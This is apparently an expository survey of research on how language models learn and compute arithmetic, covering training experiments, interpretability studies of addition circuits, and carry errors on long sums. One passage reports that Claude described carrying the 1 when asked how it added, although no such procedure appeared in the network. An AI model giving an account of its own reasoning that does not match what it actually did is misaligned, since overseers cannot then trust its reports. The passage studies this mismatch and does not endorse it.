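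A model can even learn the steps of a procedure before it reliably recalls the results of the small calculations within them. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a model with 86 million weights to predict the next token of worked solutions in Indonesian. Its 90,000 training problems covered the four basic operations on numbers of up to three digits and made up less than 5% of the possible problems. The model wrote out its working and answered more than 80% of new problems correctly. Early in training, its working followed the correct steps but contained many errors in small calculations. As these errors became rarer, accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60%.

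Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this change to mental arithmetic, because the model seemed to retrieve the small results directly once they had appeared often enough. The base-rate argument fits these small results well, even though the test problems were new.

### What pretraining on text adds

Pretraining on a large amount of ordinary prose seems to make addition easier for a language model to learn. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested this in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* using T5, a Google model pretrained to fill in gaps in text. They trained it on sums of numbers with up to 60 digits, without repeating an example. Pretrained versions with 220 million and 3 billion weights needed about a tenth as many examples to reach 100% accuracy as the same networks with random starting weights.

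Nogueira and colleagues used base 19, in which a column carries at 19 instead of ten, to test whether T5 had this head start because it had already read many sums. After training on 1,000 examples with numbers as large as 15-digit decimals, the smaller version got 97.6% of new base-19 sums right, close to its 99.3% in base ten. Networks without pretraining got none right in either base. The web contains hardly any base-19 addition, so T5 can't have been recalling answers. It may have benefited from more general skills that text also requires, such as copying symbols and matching up the corresponding items in two sequences.

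These scores depended on a notation that marks the place of every digit, so that 832 becomes "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With numbers written normally and 1,000 training examples, T5 scored zero on sums of five or more digits. After 10 million examples in normal notation, its error rate on 30-digit addition was 2.1%.

### Training without zero

The withheld numbers and the base-19 sums were new combinations of symbols that the models had practised adding. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld a whole concept, zero. They trained models on 10,000 problems such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, with two to four single-digit operands, and left out every problem that had zero as an operand or as its answer. The token "0" still appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. They then tested the models only on the problems they had left out, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

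Researchers compared a tiny model with three versions of a model the size of GPT-2. One version had no pretraining, another was pretrained on ordinary web text, and the third was pretrained on web text with the arithmetic removed. To remove it, the researchers turned most numerals into words and dropped any text that still contained symbols such as + and =. All four models did well on new problems without zero, but none learned to handle zero. Two open models with a billion weights, which had to learn arithmetic with a new set of digit tokens, also failed to handle it.

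A few examples with zero made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the model pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Across the amounts tested, it needed on average 48.5% fewer examples with zero than the model without pretraining. Since its pretraining text contained no arithmetic, this advantage must have come from language in general, as with T5 and base 19.

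Nothing in the training problems showed what zero does as an operand, so the loss was the same whatever the model did with it. That helps explain the initial failure. But the same was true of other digits when Zeng and colleagues withheld them one at a time, and the models did better with digits from the middle of the range. The hardest were zero and 9 in base 10, and zero and 7 in base 8. The researchers suggest that a model can interpolate between neighbouring digits but can't extrapolate beyond them. As initial evidence, they found that a withheld digit's embedding resembled those of more other digits when it came from the middle of the range.

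This limit rarely matters for a model trained on ordinary text, because such text contains every digit in every role. A sum the model has never read, such as 487 + 356, only combines familiar parts in a new way.

### Removing the weights behind recitation

In a full-sized language model, arithmetic has something in common with reciting memorized text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They split the weights in three of its later layers into components and estimated how sensitive the loss, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text, was to changes in each one. The average loss is more sensitive to components the model uses for many different texts than to those it uses for only a few. They removed the components with the least effect on the loss and tested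 the model again.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 44.7%, down from 67.5% for the original. In a problem about sheep, it wrote the same working as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on a test of counting objects, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on a test of true-or-false expressions.

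One explanation, which Merullo and colleagues consider possible, is that the model had stored many answers and lost them. They also suggest that exact calculation may depend on components that the model uses for little else. Their method can't easily distinguish between these two explanations. Most text contains no arithmetic, so even a fully general circuit for addition would rarely be used, and its components could rank among the weak ones.

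The size of the drops doesn't show whether the model calculates sums or recalls stored answers either. The model lost almost all of its ability to recite passages but kept about two thirds of its performance on mathematics, so it was probably not reproducing sums in the way it reproduced whole passages. But facts such as the capital of France must be stored somewhere in the weights, and performance on those fell less than performance on mathematics, so the answers to sums could be stored too.

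A comparison with an older method, BalancedSubnet, gives some support to the explanation that arithmetic depends on narrowly used machinery. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. It cut exact recitation of passages from the training text to 6% but lowered the GSM8K score only to 61.0%. It was less thorough, since the model could still recite 60% of a set of historical quotations, but a model can evidently lose much of its memorised text and keep most of its arithmetic.

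A better test would compare sums that occur in OLMo's public training text with sums that don't. If removing the weak components reduced accuracy equally on both groups, the loss of memorized answers could not explain the drop.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

Training still rewards the most frequent answers, because a model must favour the most common answer to 7 + 5 to reach a low loss, whether it uses a memorised list or a rule for adding. The same applies to parts of longer sums, since numbers ending in 7 and 5 repeatedly appear with an answer ending in 2.

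However, a sum the model has never read has no answer frequencies for it to match, and many ways of answering that sum are consistent with the training text. Which one the model learns depends on factors the base-rate argument leaves out, such as how the tokenizer splits numbers, how many different sums the text contains and what the network has already learned from other text. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, reversing the digits of the answers raised accuracy on new sums from 87% to almost 100%, although the correct answer followed every training sum in both versions.

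## What happens inside the network when it adds

A model's weights store whatever method it has learned for sums it has never read, so researchers can look for that method inside the network instead of inferring it from right and wrong answers. In most of this work, researchers ask open models to add two short numbers and answer without writing out intermediate steps.

### From the operands to the last position

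Llama 3 splits "226 - 68 =" into four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer then adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + a_i^{\,l} + m_i^{\,l}$$

Here *i* is the token's position and *l* is the layer. The term *a* comes from attention. Its components, called heads, copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The term *m* comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

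The scores for the next token depend on the final hidden state at the last position, which here is the equals sign. The embedding of an equals sign contains no information about 226 or 68, so attention has to bring that information there before the network can give 158 a high score.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced this path in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from a hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the probe worked well only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. A probe shows only that information is present in the hidden state, and the network might not use it.

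### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. Researchers run the model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the activity of every part. They then run it on "226 - 68 =", but replace one part's activity with that part's saved activity from the first problem. If 158 becomes less likely, or 38 more likely, that part affects the answer.

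Nikankin and colleagues measured the effect as

$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

where *r* is the original answer, *r′* is the answer to the other problem, and *P* and *P\** are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose a replacement halves the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and triples that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two ratios are then 3 and 2, and the effect is 1.5. Replacing a part that has nothing to do with arithmetic would give an effect near zero.

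In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had a large effect, and each copied information from one operand or the operator to the last position. The first MLP mattered at the operand and operator positions, and the MLPs in the middle and later layers raised the score of the correct answer at the last position.

The researchers then tested the whole circuit by replacing all activity outside it with the average over many arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the specific problem. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. This figure compares the correct answer's score with the highest score of any token, and is not the share of problems the circuit got right. The researchers used only problems that the full model had solved, so the circuit explains the model's successes better than its mistakes.

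### A bag of simple rules

Patching single neurons showed that most of them have little effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Roughly 45% of the neurons that were important for each operation were important only for that one.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands to find out what these neurons respond to. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to results with a particular remainder or digit pattern, or to a property of a single operand, such as the first number being even. The single-operand neurons often passed information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

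Each rule is too vague to give an answer alone, but several together can. Suppose four neurons are active for 226 − 68. One, taken from the real model, favours results from 150 to 180. The other three are invented and favour results from 140 to 165, even results, and results ending in 8, so 158 is the only result that all four favour.

| Candidate | 150–180 | 140–165 | Even | Ends in 8 | Rules satisfied |
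|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 258 | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The number 158 is the only one from 0 to 999 that satisfies all four rules, while ten others satisfy three. If each rule adds 3 to a number's score, the softmax gives 158 a probability of 55%. If each adds 5, the probability is 93%. None of these neurons stores the fact that 226 − 68 = 158, and the same neurons would help with many subtractions that were not in the model's training data. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and following an algorithm.

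The researchers matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule on their list. The matching was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems to which the rule applied. They had drawn up the list after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that people may see their own categories in a network.

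Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence. When researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because each one depends on several rules. The researchers could also use a problem's operands and answer to predict which neurons the model needed to solve it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

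In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less than in the problems it got right, because some stayed inactive when their rule applied or raised the score only weakly.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could also see when the rules appeared. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on them. More of the final rules appeared gradually after that, with no sign that they replaced a different method. The small networks, by contrast, memorised modular sums before learning to calculate them, though Pythia could also have gone through a memorising stage before step 23,000.

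### An estimate and a last digit

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that people can often interpret, and traced how these features affect one another. They found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 contributes to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which contributes to one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 contributes to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The researchers compare this step to a lookup table because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits.

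The two results together determine the answer. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. If the model combined the paths in this way, any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95, and the network would not have to carry a 1. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. A model's answer that looks like a missed carry may therefore come from a poor estimate of the sum's size.

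The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so the correct prediction was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A model can therefore use the same parts of its network to predict ordinary text and to answer a sum, which makes it more plausible that models learn to add partly from text without plus signs.

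When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating them. The base-rate argument fits the explanation better than the sum, because people usually explain addition by carrying the 1.

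The company also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that its tools may introduce some of the patterns. But other researchers have found similar features using other methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

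### Numbers on circles

Other studies examine how the network represents numbers. On a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, the number 7 is seven tenths of a turn from 0. Adding 5 moves the hand another five tenths, for a total of twelve tenths, so it stops at 2, the last digit of 12.

A network can store the position of the hand as two numbers,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

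where *a* is the number and *T*, the period, is how many marks the dial has. Moving the hand then takes only multiplication and addition, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and a similar formula holds for the sine. Researchers call these pairs Fourier features, after the mathematician who built up complicated curves from simple waves. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition used the same kind of pattern.

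In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found Fourier features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and found that its hidden states repeated most strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the hidden states also moved steadily in one direction as the number grew. The researchers therefore described a number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along one straight line. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, so they call this a helical representation.

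Several periods are useful because a dial with many marks is too imprecise on its own. On a dial with 100 marks, the hands for 82 and 83 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on a dial with two marks they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has calculated 47 + 35 = 82 using several dials and no straight line. It scores each candidate answer by taking the cosine of the angle between the candidate's hand and the hand for 82 on each dial, then adding the cosines.

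| Candidate | Score with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Score with periods 20 and 50 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 83 | 1.12 | 3.06 |
| 87 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| 92 | 3.81 | 3.12 |
| 182 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The small dials clearly rule out 83 and 87. With only four dials, 92 fits almost as well as 82, so a little noise could cause an error of exactly ten, which would look like a carrying mistake. Adding periods of 20 and 50 removes most of this ambiguity. No combination of these dials can distinguish 82 from 182, but the straight line would help with that.

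Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing a number's real hidden state with the fitted helix. At the best layer, patching in the real hidden state raised the score of the correct answer by 8.3 points, and patching in the helix raised it by 7.2. A standard method of compressing data to the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the standard compression on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably represents more about a number than the helix captures.

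They also followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for tokens. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers concentrated on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler, and did not trace the other two models in the same detail.

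*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, a 2024 paper, reports that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer from features with long periods, while attention mainly does the modular part, such as working out whether the answer is even. In GPT-J, by contrast, attention mostly moved the operands and the MLPs did most of the calculation. The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement, because the 2024 paper mainly analysed a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic.

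### How precise the numbers are

The waves are present in the embeddings before any layer has processed them. Kadlčík and colleagues used this to decode numbers from the embeddings of models that have one token for every number from 0 to 999. They trained a probe on most of the numbers and tested it on the rest, so it could succeed only if the embeddings followed a regular pattern. A probe based on waves was nearly perfect for most models and consistently better than one based on a straight line.

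The link between imprecise embeddings and wrong answers varied widely between models. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of addition errors involved an operand that the probe had misread. In Llama 3 8B, the share was 8% for addition and zero for subtraction. Both models got fewer than 0.3% of additions wrong. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%, which suggests that most of those errors had some other cause.

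OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model evidently doesn't need wave-shaped embeddings to add well.

### Neurons that turn the dials

The rules and the circles may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever the answer is even follows a simple rule and also has a period of 2. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection directly in Llama 3.1 8B, where it identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the answer grows and changes the hidden state along a circle with the same period.

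For 18 + 4, the neurons with a period of 5 together point to 2 on a five-mark dial, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Those with a period of 10 also point to 2, the last digit, and those with a period of 20 point to 2 on a twenty-mark dial. Two neurons indicate whether the answer is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected from the dial calculation.

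Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%. Most of those extra errors occurred when both operands were large, so the selection of 28 probably missed some neurons with long periods.

The same neurons also help with questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activity from one prompt into another. When they patched activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about other months, the model answered February. When they patched activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, it answered 14. The second patch also raised the probability of 114, which has the same dial readings as 14, just as 182 has the same readings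 as 82. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because questions about months never need them.

A model can therefore calculate a sum correctly and still give a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues took activity from questions about months that the model had answered incorrectly and patched it into ordinary sums. In 63% of cases, the model then wrote the correct total for the months question. In those cases, it must have gone wrong when it converted the total to a month.

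These results may not apply to other models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model that accepts images as well as text. The researchers found 22 directions in its hidden state that controlled the answer. Patching only the 11 directions that best matched Fourier features produced 23% of the effect of patching all 22. The same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B gave 84%. The dials therefore don't describe most of what controls the answer in Gemma.

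### Separate circuits for separate digits

A Llama 3 model writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it does not have to work out the digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that it still largely works them out separately. "Modular" here means that the network has separate modules for the units, tens and hundreds.

Researchers looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, and then replaced the activity of only those neurons with their activity from a different problem. In one example, the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, and the researchers replaced the activity of the units neurons with that from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with the last digit from the other problem and the first two digits unchanged.

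The replacement didn't always work. The table shows how often it changed the intended digit of a sum and left the other two alone.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When a replacement failed, the model usually kept its original answer or became less certain, and rarely changed the wrong digit. These circuits therefore affect particular digits, but other parts of the network evidently contribute too, especially in the largest model.

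Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the simple rules are parts of these digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 detects a 9 in the hundreds column, and they found such a neuron in the hundreds circuit. They also found a neuron for even results in the units circuit. However, they checked only a few neurons, and a range such as 150 to 180 doesn't correspond to a single digit.

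The studies' counts of the neurons involved also differ. Feucht and colleagues counted 28 in one layer and Nikankin and colleagues counted about 200 in each layer, while the digit circuits in Llama 3 8B included an average of 60% of a layer's neurons. This is partly because the studies counted different things. A neuron can vary with a digit without influencing the answer much, so a search for neurons that vary with the digits will find many more than a search for neurons that influence the answer.

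In all these accounts, attention brings the operands to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and later layers compute several partial facts about the answer at the same time. None of the studies found a model adding column by column from right to left, as children do on paper. The results are averages over all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, only 100 of which have two single-digit operands, so they provide little evidence about 7 + 5 in particular. A model could retrieve 12 directly and use its other mechanisms only for larger sums.

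### Symbols, words, code and pictures

Three Llama 3 models rely on some of the same neurons to solve an arithmetic problem whether it is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. A model that had merely learned continuations of strings such as "7 + 5 =" would need something different for the same sum in a story. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, searched for the important neurons separately in each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons tend to be the shared ones. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged performance in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons did little.

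Even so, the format of a problem affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of multiplication problems when they were written as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. For problems that the model had solved in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications.

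They conclude that the failures came from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from each format having its own circuit. The test only partly supports this. The successful run had the same operands and answer, so the copied activity probably already contained much of that answer. The test shows that these neurons can deliver a correct answer in either format, but not why they failed the first time.

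For addition, 54% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, but the average over the four operations was only 31%. Most of the other shared neurons matched sets of rules that overlapped between formats.

Juan and colleagues made a similar comparison between typed sums and pictures of sums in Gemma 4 12B. The directions that controlled the answer for text were only about half as effective for pictures of the same operation, and vice versa. After a rotation and a change of scale, they were 91% as effective. The model therefore seems to arrange numbers in the same pattern for text and pictures, but in different parts of its hidden state.

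Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues could also test whether it computed the second digit before writing the first. They separated the directions that determine the next digit from those with no direct effect on it. Then, between pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, they swapped only the activity along the directions with no direct effect. The model still wrote the same first digit, but in 78% of cases the second digit came from the other answer. It had evidently computed more of the answer than the digit it was about to write. A sum such as 36 + 59 requires this, because the first digit is 9 only if the units produce a carry.

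### What remains unclear about carries

Carrying seems to happen outside the digit circuits. Baeumel and colleagues tested this separately because their main experiments excluded carries. While the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity during 347 + 415, where the units are 7 + 5. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, the answer expected if the circuit also passed on the carry. The circuit therefore supplied the 2 of 12 but mostly not the 1. Researchers also failed to control carries directly in Olmo 3, a newer open model.

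Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model doesn't represent a carry as a whole number at all. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column they define a "carry potential", which adds up everything to its right:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the answer starts with 6.

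Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds its estimate down. Mistakes should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. They found this pattern, and a noise level of about 0.05 fitted the results best. At that level, their formula gives the following error rates.

| Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted error rate |
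|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1 | almost 0% |
| 1.10 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.05 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.01 | 1 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 42% |

The hardest sums are those where a small difference on the right affects a digit far to the left. The sum 2445 + 3554 is 5999, but 2446 + 3554 is 6000. For the thousands column, Φ is 0.999 in the first sum and 1.000 in the second, so noise of 0.05 would almost hide the difference that determines whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. That estimate of the noise comes from a much harder task, so the noise is probably lower for sums this short.

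This account fits well with the two paths in Claude. In both models, one signal gives the exact result for a column and another gives an approximate size, which determines whether the digit to the left goes up by one. For 36 + 59, the carry potential of the tens column is 1.5, as far as possible from a whole number, so a rough estimate is enough.

The column sums seem much more reliable than the carries. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read both from the model's last layer and calculated each digit from the decoded values. This gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time, about as often as the model itself did. Replacing the decoded carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the decoded column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

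Wen and colleagues also changed the hidden state along the direction that seemed to represent the carry. This changed the model's predicted digit, and a smaller change was enough when the carry potential was close to a whole number. The direction therefore affects the answer, at least in the example they tested. But all this evidence comes from the last layer of one small model, after most of the calculation is over. They have not identified the attention heads and neurons that produce the carry signal in earlier layers.

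## Longer sums and products answered without written working

Even a network that reliably adds short numbers has more difficulty with long ones, because it writes the leftmost digit first and that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

Adding 4,999 and 5,000 gives 9,999, but adding 4,999 and 5,001 gives 10,000. Raising one units digit by 1 changes every digit of the answer and makes it one digit longer. In the second sum, a carry from the units passes through every column, and the model has to write the resulting 1 first.

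### Looking one column ahead

Few sums require a model to look many columns ahead. To write a digit, it needs the sum of the digits in that column and the carry from the column to its right. If the digits in the column to the right add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, because an incoming 1 brings the total to 9 at most. If they add up to 10 or more, there is always a carry. If they add up to exactly 9, there is a carry only if the next column to the right produces one.

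Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, so looking one column ahead settles the carry nine times in ten. In a 20-digit sum, the units column receives no carry and is never in doubt, but any of the other 19 columns could leave a carry undecided. The chance that none of them adds up to 9 is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The last column of the table shows how often a model would get the whole sum right if it looked one column ahead and guessed at random whenever the carry was undecided.

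| Digits in each operand | No undecided carry | Whole sum correct with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 38% |
| 35 | 3% | 17% |

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) reports that a real model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, got 26% of 35-digit sums right with its reasoning mode off and a request for the sum only. That is slightly better than the 17% above, but the test had only 100 sums of that length, so the difference could be partly chance.

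### Where small models make mistakes

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. They trained probes on the hidden states of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time. While the models were producing the first digit of a three-digit sum, the probes identified the second digit much more accurately than the third, which they got right less than 24% of the time.

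The researchers then wrote 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

| Pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
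| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the errors occur where the tens add up to 9, as the proposal predicts. However, both models score above 50% in each of the last two rows. Random guessing would give only 50% in both, and always carrying or never carrying would give a high score in one row and a low score in the other. The units must therefore have had some influence on the first digit.

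Wen and colleagues' carry potential can explain this influence. For the hundreds column it is 1.01 in 246 + 155 and 0.98 in 256 + 142, just either side of 1. With the noise level of 0.05 they estimated for Qwen3-4B, their formula predicts errors in about 32% of random sums of the first kind and 24% of the second. Mistral and Gemma made errors in 19–23% and 14–29%. A noisy estimate of everything to the right therefore fits these results better than a strict limit of one column.

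Looking one column ahead gives the right first digit in 95% of ordinary three-digit sums with random digits. The models got it right in 94.6–98.0% of sums, so they mostly did a little better than this rule. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4% for the rule, but they treat every column sum from 0 to 18 as equally likely, although 9 is the most common.

Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the units. For *k* numbers, up to ten, the digits in the column to the right are not enough to determine its carry with probability (*k* − 1)/10, which is 10% for two numbers, 30% for four and 50% for six. With one solved example in the prompt, Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3 8B got 96–100% of sums right with two numbers, 44–60% with four and 5–11% with six. Every number had three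 digits, so longer operands can't explain the decline.

A long chain of carries is not always difficult. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models that wrote out their steps did best on sums constructed to carry through every column, getting 97–100% right. They got only 66–74% right on sums that looked as if they would produce a long chain but didn't. A model may therefore get 4,999 + 5,001 right because the pattern is familiar, yet fail on a less regular sum with a shorter chain.

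### Sums of up to 100 digits

Larger models make similar mistakes on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of two random numbers of equal length. Each system received 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and was told to "Write just the answer." A reply counted as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it.

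Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some models, however, did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

The researchers traced most of the mistakes to two causes, which together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all seven systems, about a quarter of the 70,000 answers contained at least one of these errors.

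One cause of errors is a borderline carry, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry. The digits in a column, plus any incoming carry, add up to 9 or 10, and the model carries a 1 when the total is 9 or fails to carry when it is 10. Most of Claude's errors were of this kind. About a fifth of all columns are borderline.

Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has roughly the same chance *p* of getting each borderline carry wrong, regardless of whether it gets the others right. It then answers a sum with *n* borderline carries correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows what this implies for typical sums.

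| Chance of error per borderline carry | 20 digits (4 borderline carries) | 50 digits (10) | 100 digits (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

A model that handles 95% of borderline carries correctly would thus fail on most 100-digit sums, even though it adds each column no less accurately than in a short sum. To test the formula, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and recorded where the first carrying error occurred. The results were close to the prediction for several models, especially Gemma 3 27B. Some models were more reliable than predicted at the last borderline carry.

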